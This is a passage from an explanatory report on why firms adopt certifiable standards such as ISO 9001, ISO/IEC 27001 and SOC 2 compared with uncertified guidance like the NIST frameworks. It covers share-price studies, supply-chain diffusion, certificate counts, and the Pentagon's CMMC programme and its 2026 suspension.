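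This saving depends on the number of customers. In the example, the certificate breaks even once 20 customers accept it. A start-up with three customers would save at most $4,500, so it would need another reason to pay $30,000, such as a large contract it can't win without a certificate. A certificate can remain worth its price long after every competitor has one and buyers have stopped treating it as a mark of quality, because customers still have no reason to go back to their questionnaires.

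These benefits depend on customers accepting the certificate in place of their own questionnaires. Some buyers in the Delve case asked for further evidence anyway, and a supplier whose customers all do that pays for the audit and still has to answer the questionnaires.

### Growth at certified factories

Terlaak and King used 11 years of data on American manufacturing facilities to test whether buyers reward certification. Facilities grew faster after they obtained ISO 9000 certificates, and the effect was greater where buyers have more trouble getting information about suppliers. This is what we would expect if buyers use the certificate to fill gaps in their knowledge.

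Even a small difference in growth adds up. Suppose, to take an invented figure, that a certificate added 1 percentage point to a factory's annual growth. After five years the factory would be about 5 per cent larger than it would have been without the certificate. If it would otherwise sell $10 million of goods a year, that is an extra $500,000 in annual sales. At an assumed profit margin of 10 per cent, those sales would add $50,000 a year in profit, which could well cover the cost of staying certified.

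Terlaak and King also looked for an effect on operational performance and found no significant one. If certified factories had grown because the standard made them more efficient, the study should have found efficiency gains too. Growth without those gains suggests that customers were responding to the certificate.

Factories that were already growing may be the ones that apply for certification. Terlaak and King checked for this kind of selection and still found the growth effect. But they could not assign certificates at random, and no statistical check can fully replace that. For example, a factory might grow after certification because it hired an ambitious new manager who both got it certified and found new customers.

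Even if the certificate did cause the growth, buyers may not have learned anything from it about quality. A car maker might refuse to order from uncertified suppliers, in which case the certificate would bring in orders whether or not certified factories were any better. The standard could also have improved the factories in ways that the study's measures missed, even though the study found no significant operational effect.

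The result may not apply to a market where most firms have a certificate. Some of the extra growth probably came from customers who would otherwise have bought from uncertified competitors. If those competitors all get certified, they can win the customers back.

### Share prices after certification

Researchers can use a listed company's share price to estimate what investors think a certificate is worth. In an event study, they predict how the shares would have moved over a few days, given what the rest of the market did, and subtract that from the actual movement to get the abnormal return. *The stock market impact of information security investments* (Malliouris and Simpson, 2019) illustrates the method with Capita, a British outsourcing company. On 6 December 2017 one of Capita's subsidiaries renewed a certificate under Cyber Essentials, the UK government's basic security scheme. The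 model predicted that Capita's shares would rise 0.039 per cent that day. They rose 0.787 per cent, an abnormal return of 0.748 per cent, and the abnormal returns over six trading days added up to 4.129 per cent. A subsidiary's renewal is very unlikely to have made all of Capita 4 per cent more valuable. Share prices move for many other reasons, and an event study works only if their effects cancel out across many companies.

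Deane and colleagues studied 111 announcements of ISO/IEC 27001 certification by US-listed companies from 2005 to 2015, leaving out 13 others that coincided with news such as a major court case. The companies' shares gained an average of 0.72 per cent over the day of the announcement and the day before, and did not fall back in the following 20 trading days. The average gain was 1.02 per cent from 2013 onwards, when several huge data breaches had made the news, and a statistically insignificant 0.45 per cent before that.

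For the median company, worth about $6.9 billion, the 0.72 per cent gain would be $49 million, hundreds of times the average cost of a certificate. Deane and colleagues put the gain at $263 million by using the average market value. This is misleading, because a few giants pull up the average and the largest third of the companies showed no significant effect. Investors may have been reacting to what the announcement suggested about the company's security as a whole, or about the customers it hoped to win. Companies also choose which certificates to announce and when.

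Malliouris and Simpson found the opposite. They took the dates of up to 76 ISO/IEC 27001 certifications from the public register of the accreditation body for Australia and New Zealand. Most of the certifications were from 2016 to 2018, and the companies came from more than 20 countries. In the 74 cases with enough data, shares fell by an average of 1.17 per cent over six trading days, and about 70 per cent of the reactions were negative. Malliouris and Simpson suggest that investors may expect the programme to cost more than it saves, or may be unpleasantly surprised that the company had not already secured its data. Most of the certificates belonged to subsidiaries and few investors were probably watching the register, which would explain a lack of reaction but not a fall.

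The same study has a more favourable result for Cyber Essentials. After 145 certifications at large British companies, shares rose by an average of 1.06 per cent over six days. A few very large gains account for much of that average. The median was only 0.20 per cent, and the average falls to 0.30 per cent when Malliouris and Simpson limit the influence of extreme values. If the effect is real, a simple explanation is that suppliers need the certificate to bid for some government contracts. Investors can see that benefit without knowing anything about the company's security.

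Other researchers found no effect. *An Empirical Investigation of the Economic Value of Information Security Management System Standards* (Shoraka, 2011) reports that markets did not react to certification, and that they treated certified and uncertified firms alike after a security breach. Özmen and colleagues describe a 2011 study of 32 American companies by Shoraka and a co-author, and a 2016 study in which Hsu and colleagues found no benefit for 25 European and American firms. Samples this small would probably miss an effect as small as the one Deane and colleagues found. Their average gain, across 111 announcements, was about two and a half times its standard error. With 32 equally variable companies, the same gain would be only about 1.3 times its standard error, too little to count as significant. These null results are therefore weak evidence against a modest gain. The fall that Malliouris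 and Simpson found is a more serious conflict, and the share-price evidence as a whole does not settle whether investors value the certificate.

Results from company accounts are somewhat better. In *Information security and value creation*, Podrecca, Culot and colleagues (2022) link ISO/IEC 27001 certification to higher profitability and labour productivity and, less consistently, to higher sales. According to Özmen and colleagues, the sample was 143 US-listed companies. The productivity gain would be an operational benefit of a kind Terlaak and King did not find for ISO 9000, but well-run firms may also be more likely to get certified.

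The share-price studies contain some evidence that small firms benefit more. *Meta-Standards and Order-Qualifiers* (McGuire, 2005) found no overall effect among 204 firms that obtained ISO 9000 certificates between 1999 and 2002, but the small ones gained between 0.63 and 0.85 per cent. In the study by Deane and colleagues, the smallest third gained 1.25 per cent and the largest third 0.40 per cent. The signalling model predicts this pattern, since outsiders know less about small firms. The evidence is thin, because each group in the second study had only 37 announcements and the gain for small firms was only weakly significant.

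## How ISO 9001, ISO/IEC 27001 and SOC 2 spread

A certificate is worth more to a supplier when more buyers ask for it, and buyers can ask for it more easily once many suppliers have one. At the start, few buyers ask and few suppliers are certified. A buyer who insisted on an ISO 9001 certificate in 1987 would have had very few suppliers to choose from. Governments and very large companies started the process by requiring certificates from suppliers that depended too heavily on their business to refuse.

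### From the first buyer to its suppliers' suppliers

*Global Competition, Institutions, and the Diffusion of Organizational Practices* (Guler, Guillén and Macpherson, 2002) traces the early demand for ISO 9000 to energy, defence and telecommunications equipment, industries in which the state was a customer, a producer or both. When ISO based ISO 9000 on BS 5750, a quality standard that the British Standards Institution had published in 1979, British firms already held about 6,000 BS 5750 certificates. The British government backed certification, and the European Community wrote it into some of the rules for its single market. In September 1993, British firms held 28,096 of the world's 46,571 ISO 9000 certificates.

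Large companies then asked their suppliers for certification too. Guler and colleagues cite a 1991 survey in which more than half of the large firms in five European countries required certified supplies. Multinationals took the requirement abroad. By 1992, big foreign companies in Singapore were asking suppliers there for certificates. More recently, according to the World Bank, foreign firms brought ISO 9001 into Tunisia's car-parts industry, which employs 90,000 people.

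A certified supplier has a reason to ask its own suppliers for certificates. ISO 9001 requires a firm to control what it buys, since a faulty part can ruin a good product. The standard does not require the firm's suppliers to be certified, but asking for a certificate is an easy way for the firm to show an auditor that it chose them carefully. A car maker may therefore ask a brake maker for a certificate, and the brake maker may ask the foundry that casts its metal.

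Rivals follow because they would otherwise lose contracts. Suppose a parts maker bids for 20 contracts a year, wins four and makes $20,000 on each of those. A certificate would cost it $30,000 a year. If a quarter of its buyers insist on one, the firm loses one contract, or $20,000, by staying uncertified, which is less than the certificate would cost. If half of them insist, it loses two contracts, or $40,000, and should certify. Each firm that certifies also makes it safer for the next buyer to insist, because that buyer will still get enough bids.

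An official who runs a tender can check in minutes whether a bidder has a certificate, and can defend rejecting a bidder that doesn't. If the tender instead required bidders to "follow good quality practice", the official would have to judge each bidder's practice and argue about the result.

Some powerful buyers did not rely on certificates. Hewlett-Packard, Motorola, Xerox and the three big American car makers used criteria based on ISO 9000 to approve suppliers themselves, and in the late 1990s some multinationals proposed letting suppliers report their own compliance. A buyer with enough inspectors or leverage can spread a standard's content without an outside auditor. Guler and colleagues expected suppliers to get certified anyway, because one customer's approval does not help much with others.

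### What the certificate counts show

ISO surveys certification bodies every year and counts the valid certificates that accredited ones have issued. The 2020 figures below come from ISO (2021), the 2022 figures from a later ISO table, and the 2023 and 2024 totals from *ISO Survey 2024*, an infographic by the certification company GlobalSTD. The figures include ISO 14001, the environmental standard, for comparison.

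| End of year | ISO 9001 | ISO 9001 in China | ISO 14001 | ISO/IEC 27001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 916,842 | 324,621 | 348,218 | 44,486 |
| 2022 | 1,265,216 | about 552,000 | 528,903 | 71,549 |
| 2023 | 837,978 | Not reported | 300,410 | 47,291 |
| 2024 | 1,474,118 | 651,851 | 676,232 | 96,709 |

The Chinese figures for 2020 come from CQI, a British professional body for quality managers. Those for 2022 come from Statista's *Countries with the highest number of valid ISO 9001 certificates worldwide* (2024), and those for 2024 come from GlobalSTD.

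The recorded number of ISO 9001 certificates fell by a third in 2023, when China's accreditation body did not take part in the survey, according to the German Environment Agency (Umweltbundesamt, *Weltweite Anzahl an ISO 14001 Zertifikaten*, 2025). Kline's *ISO 9001 Certification Number* also attributes the drop to the missing Chinese data. The other figures support this explanation. If certification outside China had been shrinking, the 2023 total should have been below the roughly 713,000 certificates the rest of the world had in 2022, but it was about 838,000.

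The recovery in 2024 is just as misleading. GlobalSTD shows a rise of 76 per cent, or 636,140 ISO 9001 certificates, but China's 651,851 certificates more than account for it. Outside China, the number hardly changed between 2023 and 2024. ISO/IEC 27001 still grew without China's 33,359 certificates, to 63,350 in 2024, about a third more than the total for 2023.

Some of that growth may come from better reporting. Certification bodies took part in the older surveys voluntarily, and ISO warned readers to consider this before drawing conclusions about trends. GlobalSTD took its 2024 figures from the CertSearch database. Accredited certification bodies had to upload their certificates to it by 26 October 2024, according to UKAS (2024), the British accreditation body. The German accreditation body, DAkkS, does not enforce this rule and warns in *No obligation to use the IAF CertSearch database*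 that uploading the data may be unlawful, so the database may miss some German certificates.

Comparisons with the years before 2018 are even riskier, because ISO changed how it counted certificates in 2017 and 2018. Earlier surveys counted some certificates once for every site they covered, as CQI's *The value of ISO certification* explains. A company with one certificate for ten factories could have counted ten times before the change and once after it. ISO (2017) used the older method when it reported 1,106,356 ISO 9001 certificates for 2016, well above the 2020 figure.

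IAF CertSearch's *ISO Survey* page lists 2024 as the most recent year. SQS, a Swiss certification body, expected 2025 to be the first year in which it had more registrations for ISO/IEC 27001 than for ISO 45001, the workplace safety standard. SQS is only one company, so this is only a hint about 2025.

### Following the trade routes

Counts alone cannot show why firms got certified. Guler and colleagues tested several explanations with data from 85 countries between 1993 and 1998. They compared each country with itself over time, which removes the influence of anything about the country that stayed the same. One of their measures captures how closely a country trades with countries that already have many certificates:

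exposure = sum over all trading partners of (partner's certificates × partner's share of trade²).

Suppose a country does 60 per cent of its trade with a partner that has 10,000 certificates and 40 per cent with one that has 1,000. Its exposure is 0.6² × 10,000 + 0.4² × 1,000, or 3,760. If the shares were reversed, it would be 1,960. Squaring the shares gives extra weight to a country's main partners, whose customers are hardest to ignore.

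Guler and colleagues estimated that 10 per cent more exposure went with about 7 per cent more certificates the following year. A 10 per cent rise in foreign investment relative to the size of the economy went with nearly 4 per cent more, and the same rise in government consumption with between 4 and 5 per cent more. They also measured rivalry between countries by how much they traded in the same kinds of products. When a country's rivals had 10 per cent more certificates, it had a little over 1 per cent more itself. The number of technical publications, a proxy for expertise in quality management, made no clear difference.

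These results fit every step of the chain, but the evidence is stronger for some steps than others. When Guler and colleagues used a simpler statistical method, the effects of trade partners and foreign investment remained significant, but those of government and rivals did not. They argue that the simpler method is poorly suited to this kind of data. Government consumption is also a crude measure of government purchasing, since it includes teachers' pay. The data start six years after the first certificates, too late to capture the early push from European governments.

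*Uneven geographies of organizational practice*, a study of 130 countries from 1995 to 2001, likewise found more certificates in countries that exported more to the European Union and had more multinationals. But country totals cannot show whether customers asked their suppliers to get certified. A country's exports to Europe and its number of certified firms might have risen together because its manufacturers were improving.

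Data on individual firms give more direct evidence of how the standard spread. Corbett (2006), in *Global Diffusion of ISO 9000 Certification Through Supply Chains*, used a survey of more than 5,000 firms in nine countries to test whether European firms certified first and required the same of their suppliers, including foreign ones, and whether the standard then spread within the suppliers' countries to firms that did not export to Europe. The results were consistent with part of the global spread having moved up supply chains in this way. European customers' requirements do not directly explain the last step, because the firms involved had no European customers. Those firms may have been copying their neighbours or responding to local buyers.

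Anderson, Daly and Johnson (1999) compared 514 certified firms in the United States and Canada with 1,965 uncertified ones. According to Guler and colleagues' summary of the study, certified firms were more likely to face customer requirements and regulation. They were also more likely to have adopted total quality management, an earlier approach to reducing defects throughout a company, so customer pressure was not the whole explanation. Firms that already took quality seriously had less work to do to pass the audit, which would also make the certificate a useful signal.

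### The narrower spread of ISO/IEC 27001

ISO/IEC 27001 has spread mainly among firms that handle other people's data. *Exploring the Adoption of the International Information Security Management System Standard ISO/IEC 27001* (Mirtsch, Kinne and Blind, 2021) found only 2,664 firms whose websites mentioned the standard in a panel of more than 900,000 German firms. Almost half of the certified firms provided information and communications services, and larger and more innovative firms were more likely to be certified. Adoption is far higher among technology companies. Özmen and colleagues found it at more than a third of those they checked in Finland.

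Many of the German websites referred to a partner's certificate instead of the firm's own. For example, a small software company might tell customers that its data centre is certified. This shows that customers' interest in certification extends to a firm's suppliers. But if customers accept the data centre's certificate, the software company has less reason to get its own, even though its staff could still leak the data.

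Governments have also pushed companies to get certified. *Adoption of the Information Security Management System Standard ISO/IEC 27001* (Mirtsch, 2023) reports that German authorities require energy providers to submit certificates under the country's critical infrastructure rules. Elsewhere, certificates may partly make up for weak regulation. In a study of 128 countries from 2006 to 2017, Mirtsch, Pohlisch and Blind found signs that organisations use the certificate as a signal, especially where rules are less strict.

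Earlier certificates may also have made this one easier to get. In a survey that Mirtsch describes, more than 90 per cent of 25 certified Portuguese firms also held ISO 9001. A firm that already runs internal audits and keeps records for one standard can reuse much of that work for the next, which lowers its costs even if customers don't ask for the certificate more often.

### SOC 2 without a register

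SOC 2 reports are confidential, and no public register or equivalent of the ISO survey counts them, so nobody can say with confidence how many companies have one or how fast the number is growing. The figures that circulate tend to come from companies with a commercial interest. One example is Delve's count of its own customers, some of whom may not have bought a SOC 2 report.

Some indirect evidence suggests that SOC 2 is common in the United States. According to GlobalSTD, American organisations held 4,260 ISO/IEC 27001 certificates in 2024, or 4.4 per cent of the world total. That is very few for a country with such a large software industry, and a likely reason is that American customers accept SOC 2 instead. The leaked Delve files contained about six SOC 2 reports for every ISO/IEC 27001 form, although one vendor's clients may not be typical.

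SOC 2 reports can create demand for further SOC 2 reports. Suppose the job-screening firm runs its product on a cloud company's servers. The firm's report can cover the cloud company's controls, but that requires the cloud company's cooperation, so firms usually leave them out. The firm then has to show that it monitors the cloud company, and the easiest way is to get and read the cloud company's own SOC 2 report. The same applies to its payroll provider and any other supplier that handles the data. This resembles how ISO 9001 spread, but researchers cannot test it in the same way because there is no count or register of SOC 2 reports.

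### Managers' reasons for getting certified

Managers cite customers' demands when researchers ask why they sought certification, as we would expect if those demands drive it, but they often cite other reasons first. *ISO 9000* (1997) reports a postal survey of 4,250 certified organisations, of which 1,220 replied. Marketing was a secondary reason for seeking certification, and respondents valued better processes and profitability more than marketing benefits.

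Research led Michael Toffel of Harvard Business School to a different view. He says in Quality Digest's *Exploring the Value of Independent Third-Party Certification* (2012) that firms certify against standards such as ISO 9001 mainly to meet the requirements of current and potential customers. A certification body wrote the article, but it had no obvious reason to prefer this explanation to one about better quality.

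The two findings may conflict less than they seem to. A manager whose biggest customer threatens to leave may not think of the certificate as marketing. People also like to give respectable reasons for their decisions, and wanting to improve sounds better than being told to. Managers surveyed after certification may also be describing the benefits they found rather than their reasons for applying. In an American survey from the mid-1990s, which Quality Digest's *Quality Standards Update* describes, 95 per cent of certified companies reported internal benefits and 85 per cent external ones. The external benefits included fewer quality audits by customers, which suggests that many customers had been auditing these companies before.

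Some firms certified because of outside pressure. In *ISO 9000 among Australian companies* (Jones, Arndt and Kustin, 1997), companies that felt they had to "obtain a certificate" reported fewer benefits than those that wanted to perform better.

Surveys of why organisations adopt ISO/IEC 27001 are small, and their findings differ. Mirtsch reviews several. Eight certified organisations in Saudi Arabia named better security as their main motive, followed by competitive advantage, and did not mention customer requirements. In a Czech survey of 33 organisations, the top motive was compliance with a national cybersecurity law. In Indonesia, tender requirements were among the motives. These samples are too small to tell us much about how certified firms in general rank their motives, but they suggest that the main source of pressure varies by country.

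### Firms that give certification up

A certificate lapses unless the firm keeps paying for audits, so the firm can drop it at each renewal. If firms certify mainly because their customers ask them to, we would expect them to drop their certificates when customers stop asking.

Kline reports that the number of ISO 9001 certificates in the United States fell from a peak of around 45,000 in 2006 to an estimated 26,833 in 2023, and suggests that outsourcing manufacturing may be part of the reason. If so, the decline would fit the supply-chain account, since demand for certificates would have moved abroad with the factories.

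However, much of the fall may not be real. In 2006, the survey still counted some certificates once per site. GlobalSTD gives 28,783 American certificates for 2024, and worldwide each ISO 9001 certificate covered an average of about 1.57 sites that year. If that average applies to the United States, those certificates covered about 45,000 sites, almost the same as the 2006 peak. Kline also cites an estimate of more than 2,700 certificates lost between 2022 and 2023, which the earlier change in counting cannot explain. But the higher figure for 2024 suggests that the loss either reversed or came partly from incomplete reporting.

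Certificate totals would be a poor guide even if they were accurate. If 5,000 firms in a country dropped their certificates and 5,000 others got one, the total would not change. A firm may also disappear from the count because it closed or merged with another. A proper test would follow individual firms and record whether their customers still asked for the certificate when it came up for renewal.

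### ISO 14001, which buyers require less often

ISO 14001 offers a better test. It works much like ISO 9001, with similar audits by many of the same certification bodies, but Toffel says companies less often require their suppliers to adopt environmental standards. He gives this as one reason fewer firms have adopted them. Outside China, there were about 295,000 ISO 14001 certificates and 822,000 ISO 9001 certificates in 2024, or roughly 36 ISO 14001 certificates for every 100 ISO 9001 certificates.

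Still, 295,000 is a lot of certificates for a standard that buyers rarely require. Regulation probably accounts for some of them. Mirtsch, Kinne and Blind summarise Delmas and Montes Sancho (2011) as finding that pressure from regulation and similar mandates dominated the early adoption of ISO 14001, while trade and shared professional norms mattered more later. Firms may also get certified to stand out from competitors, which Toffel points out is easier when customers rarely require the standard.

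The three ISO standards also spread at very different speeds. Eleven years after publication, the ISO 9000 standards had 271,847 certificates (in 1998), ISO 14001 had 154,572 (in 2007) and ISO/IEC 27001 had 33,290 (in 2016). All three were certifiable throughout, so that doesn't explain why ISO 9000 had about eight times as many certificates as ISO/IEC 27001. ISO/IEC 27001 had a smaller natural market, because a foundry has less reason than a data centre to prove that it protects information. Weak demand also held it back, as with the German firms that followed the standard without a certificate.

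## What happens to guidance that nobody certifies

The NIST Cybersecurity Framework is the strongest example of companies adopting guidance that doesn't lead to a certificate. NIST published it in February 2014, after a presidential order to help operators of power grids, banks and other critical infrastructure defend against cyber attacks. The first version sorted security work under five headings (Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover) and let each organisation decide how far to go under each. NIST has never certified anyone against it, yet it soon became one of the most widely used security frameworks in the United States.

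### How far the Cybersecurity Framework spread

In February 2016, NIST's *Cybersecurity "Rosetta Stone" Celebrates Two Years of Success* cited an estimate by the research company Gartner that 30 per cent of American organisations used the framework, and a forecast that 50 per cent would by 2020. Gartner presumably had larger organisations in mind, because the United States has about six million firms with employees, and it is hard to believe that nearly two million of them were using a cybersecurity framework in 2016.

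Surveys from the same period also found wide use of the NIST framework. In Route Fifty's *Survey* (2015) of 150 IT and security professionals in the federal government, 53 per cent said their agency was fully implementing the framework and another 29 per cent said it was partly implementing it. In 2016 the same polling company questioned 338 American IT and security professionals, and Tenable's *Survey Report* lists the framework among the most widely used, along with ISO/IEC 27001 and the payment card industry's security standard. According to a press report by Gabe Friedman, 43 per cent had adopted it or planned to within a year. More respondents planned to adopt it than any other framework, although the share already using it may have been low.

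Tenable's *Trends in Cybersecurity Frameworks and Foundational Controls*, a follow-up survey of 324 decision makers at companies with more than 100 employees, reports that overall framework adoption had stalled and that only the NIST framework had gained users. Security vendors paid for all these surveys, and people who agree to answer questions about security frameworks are probably more likely than most to use one. But the Center for Internet Security, which co-sponsored the follow-up, publishes a rival set of controls and had no reason to favour NIST's.

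An executive order in May 2017 helped adoption by requiring every federal agency to manage its cybersecurity risk with the framework. The order can't explain the earlier figures, but some organisations were already under pressure to use the framework. JD Supra, a legal commentary site, reports the reasons respondents gave in the 2016 survey: 70 per cent considered the framework best practice, 29 per cent said a business partner required it, 28 per cent cited a federal contract and 20 per cent cited another organisation. Respondents could give more than one reason, but the answers show that buyers sometimes demand a framework that has no certificate.

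The government had trouble finding out how many companies used the framework. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, recommended in *Critical Infrastructure Protection* that agencies develop ways to measure adoption in the industries they oversee. By November 2019 the Department of Defense had a process for monitoring whether its contracts met the cybersecurity rules in its own purchasing regulations. Contractors had to follow those rules anyway, so GAO could learn little from this about voluntary adoption.

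### Why "we use it" differs from "we were audited"

Survey respondents decide for themselves what counts as using a framework. A company that has copied the five headings onto a slide and one that has spent a year working through every category under them could both truthfully say that they are partly implementing the framework. A certificate has the weaknesses of any audit, but it records that an outsider compared a stated part of the company with fixed requirements on a known date.

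Surveys and certificate counts also measure different populations. If 82 per cent of 150 federal employees say their agency uses the framework, this doesn't mean that 82 per cent of agencies do, because many of those employees may work for the same few agencies. Surveys therefore tend to overstate the use of guidance, while certificate counts understate the use of certifiable standards because they leave out everyone who follows a standard without certification. Readers can't tell which kind is more popular by comparing the two figures.

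American defence contractors show how uncertain self-reports can be. Those that hold sensitive government information score themselves against 110 security requirements. A contractor starts with 110 points and deducts one, three or five for each requirement it fails to meet, so the score can fall below zero. CyberSheath, which sells compliance services, commissions a regular survey of these scores. Defense and Munitions reported an average of −12 in an edition released before the Pentagon started enforcing its new rules. Infosecurity Magazine's *US Defense Contractors Admit Their Rising CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* (2026) reports that the average was +33 by 2025 and +51 in May 2026.

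Over the same period, contractors became less sure of their scores. The share who were very or extremely confident that their score was accurate fell from 94 per cent in 2024 to 89 per cent in 2025 and 65 per cent in 2026, when the survey covered 302 contractors. Some may have inflated their scores to win contracts. But in May 2026 many contractors still expected an outside assessment within a year or so, and those preparing for one may have read the requirements more closely and realised that their old answers were too generous. The survey results don't distinguish between these explanations.

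Outside assessments have caught some of the errors. In a study that MeriTalk covered in August 2026, 63 per cent of the contractors that had gone through a third-party assessment said they passed at the first attempt. Nearly all had paid a specialist firm to help them prepare. More than a third fell short at first, though they were presumably among the better-prepared contractors.

### The thin record of the NIST AI framework

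It is harder to say how many organisations use the NIST AI Risk Management Framework, because NIST keeps no register of users. ISACA (2026), a professional association for IT audit, security and governance, polled more than 3,400 people in those fields worldwide, but its summary of the results has no figure for the NIST framework. The summary does report that 38 per cent of organisations had a formal, comprehensive AI policy, up from 28 per cent in 2025, while 30 per cent had a limited policy and 25 per cent had none.

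These figures put a rough upper limit on how many organisations fully use the framework. Its Govern function calls for policies on AI risk, so an organisation with no AI policy can't be following all of it, and one with a limited policy probably isn't either. That leaves at most about 38 per cent, and many of those organisations may have written their policies without consulting NIST. Other answers suggest the true figure is much lower. The framework's Manage function covers preparation for shutting down AI systems, but more than half of the respondents didn't know how long their organisation would take to halt one after a security incident, and 39 per cent didn't know whether it had a documented process for doing so.

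The poll is a better guide to whether AI governance is spreading than to why it is spreading. A ten-point rise in one year shows that many organisations wrote AI policies, but ISO/IEC 42001 is so new that very few of them can have needed one for a certificate. They may have been responding to customers, new laws or their own staff's use of chatbots.

### From BS 7799 to ISO/IEC 27001

Guidance that later became certifiable offers a better test of whether certifiability matters. The classic case is British Standard 7799, which the British Standards Institution published in 1995 as a code of practice for information security, based on what large companies were already doing. Most of it was written as advice about what an organisation "should" do, so an auditor had nothing definite to check.

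The institution added a second part a few years later. *Celebrating the outreach of information security management standards* (Humphries, 2024) dates it to 1997. The second part used "shall" instead of "should" and required a company to assess its risks, choose safeguards and record its reasons, all of which an auditor could check. Accredited certification began in 1999. The second part became ISO/IEC 27001 in 2005, while the code of practice remained a separate guidance document, now called ISO/IEC 27002.

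The code of practice gained a great deal from the change. The annex to ISO/IEC 27001 takes its list of controls from the code, so every certified company has to consider the code's advice. The certificate gives companies a reason to read guidance they might otherwise have ignored.

But this history doesn't show how much difference certifiability made to adoption. Nobody counted how many companies followed the code of practice before 1999, so there is no baseline. The number of certificates also nearly tripled between 2016 and 2024, long after accredited certification began, so something besides certifiability must have changed. In this period, companies moved their data to outside cloud providers, and large data breaches made customers more nervous about their suppliers. A certifiable standard was already available to meet the resulting demand, but without that demand it might have stayed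 a niche product.

### Defence suppliers who vouched for themselves

The second case comes from the US Department of Defense. NIST wrote Special Publication 800-171 to protect sensitive but unclassified government information, such as technical drawings. Its 110 requirements cover areas including passwords, staff training and incident handling. The Pentagon has written them into its contracts since 2016, so they are compulsory for defence suppliers. An obligation to follow a standard usually comes with an outside check, but for years the Pentagon largely took its suppliers' word that they complied.

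The few checks that the government did make found poor compliance. The DoD Inspector General's *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information on Contractor-Owned Networks* (2019) selected 26 contractors and assessed the nine to which the rules applied. All nine had deficiencies, including weak passwords and known vulnerabilities that had not been fixed. The Pentagon's contracting offices had no process for verifying a supplier's security before awarding a contract. A 2022 review of ten research contractors found violations at every one, according to *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*, from the Washington think tank CSIS.

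These samples were small, and the 2019 auditors did not choose one representative of all contractors. Even a contractor that met 105 of the 110 requirements would count as non-compliant, but the average self-score of −12 suggests that many fell far short of that. The rules as written were also lenient. A contractor could comply by either implementing the 110 requirements or developing a plan to implement them, according to a later report by the DoD Inspector General.

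Congress responded by telling the Pentagon to build a consistent framework, and the Pentagon set up the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) programme in 2020. Suppliers complained about its cost and complexity, so the Pentagon simplified it in 2021 and completed the main rule in October 2024. CMMC has three levels. Suppliers with only basic contract information assess themselves against 15 requirements. Those with more sensitive information have to meet all 110 requirements, and most would need an assessment by an accredited private firm every three years. Those with the most critical information have to meet 24 more, which government assessors check. The Pentagon planned to introduce the programme in four phases.

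| Phase | Planned start | What it adds | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 November 2025 | Self-assessment as a condition of new contracts | In force |
| 2 | 10 November 2026 | Assessment by private firms | Suspended |
| 3 | November 2027 | Assessment by the government at the highest level | Suspended |
| 4 | November 2028 | All covered contracts | Suspended |

On 13 July 2026, the Pentagon suspended outside assessments under CMMC, four months before they were due to become widespread. Its chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, wrote in a memo that CMMC was "structurally incompatible" with the need to bring in more suppliers (Ramish and Prince, 2026, *DOD's Cyber Certification Pause May Heighten FCA Risks*). Contracting officers had to remove the requirement for outside assessment from current solicitations and existing contracts (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026, *Department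 of Defense Suspends CMMC Phase II*). The 110 requirements still apply, and the department says it will enforce them through self-assessments and a limited number of government assessments (DoD CIO, *About CMMC*).

The Pentagon then asked for comments and received more than 1,100 responses. Over half supported the suspension, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). In late October a task force set out possible reforms, which Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) describes as short- and medium-term steps. One option was to restart the outside assessments in a narrower form. As of 30 October the Pentagon had approved no changes and set no new date, according to Hive Systems' *CMMC Pause*.

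Companies had been getting certified ahead of the deadline. *Rulemaking by Memo* (McLaughlin and Rishikof, 2026), which opposes the suspension, reports figures from the programme's accreditation body. New certificates at the second level rose from 123 in November 2025 to 279 in June 2026, and totalled 1,666 over the eight months. The Pentagon had expected about 500 in the first year. Some of the demand came from large contractors, which, according to CSIS, were asking small suppliers to meet the second level even for work that did not involve sensitive information.

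These numbers are small next to the roughly 100,000 companies that the Pentagon says would need an assessment. GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026) counted 92 authorised assessment firms and 633 certified assessors in December 2025, and criticised the Pentagon for having no documented plan in case that was too few. McLaughlin and Rishikof reply that the assessors were not busy, since they could have handled more than 400 assessments a month at half their capacity. That shows there was no queue in June, but not that assessors could have met the full requirement. At 800 a month, 100,000 assessments would take more than ten years, and each certificate lasts only three. Unlike guidance, a certifiable standard can spread only as fast as auditors can check companies against it.

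### Rewards that guidance can carry

Guidance costs less to adopt than a standard that requires certification. The US Small Business Administration estimates that compliance costs a small defence contractor about $593,800 with an outside assessment and $388,600 with a self-assessment, so the outside check accounts for about a third of the total. (The Pentagon's own estimate is only about $102,000, of which $31,000 goes to the assessment firm.) Most of the money goes on the security work itself. A company that follows voluntary guidance can avoid much of that cost too, because it can skip the expensive parts and still say that it uses the framework. Guidance may therefore spread widely without changing very much.

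Regulators can also give companies a reason to follow guidance without making it compulsory. When American bank regulators retired their own cybersecurity assessment tool in August 2025, they pointed banks to the NIST Cybersecurity Framework, among other resources. A bank that organises its security around the framework can expect an examiner to understand its answers. IDC's *Implementing the NIST Cybersecurity Framework in the Digital Enterprise* calls adoption a signal to business partners, customers and regulators. It is a poor signal in Spence's sense, because a company with bad security can announce that it uses the framework as easily as a company with good security.

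The announcement is more believable when lying is risky. A contractor that knowingly makes a false statement to get paid by the US government can owe triple damages under the False Claims Act. Ramish and Prince warn that the suspension of CMMC may increase this risk for contractors, which now have to vouch for themselves without an outside assessor's finding to support them. But the same threat existed during the years when auditors found such poor compliance, so it was not enough by itself.

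Some states give a legal defence to companies that follow guidance. Under a 2018 Ohio law, a company has a defence against certain data breach lawsuits if its security programme reasonably conforms to a recognised framework, whether or not it is certified. The law names both the NIST Cybersecurity Framework and the ISO/IEC 27000 family.

Texas has done something similar for AI. Under its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, a company can escape liability if it discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's generative AI companion or another recognised AI risk framework. The act mostly bans building or using AI with intent to cause certain harms, such as unlawful discrimination, so an ordinary company will rarely need the defence.

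Colorado's AI law, as passed in 2024, would have mattered more to the job-screening firm because it covered systems that help make important decisions such as hiring. It offered a defence to a company that found and fixed a violation and otherwise complied with the NIST AI framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or an equivalent. The legislature has since changed the law, so the firm would need to check the current text before relying on that defence.

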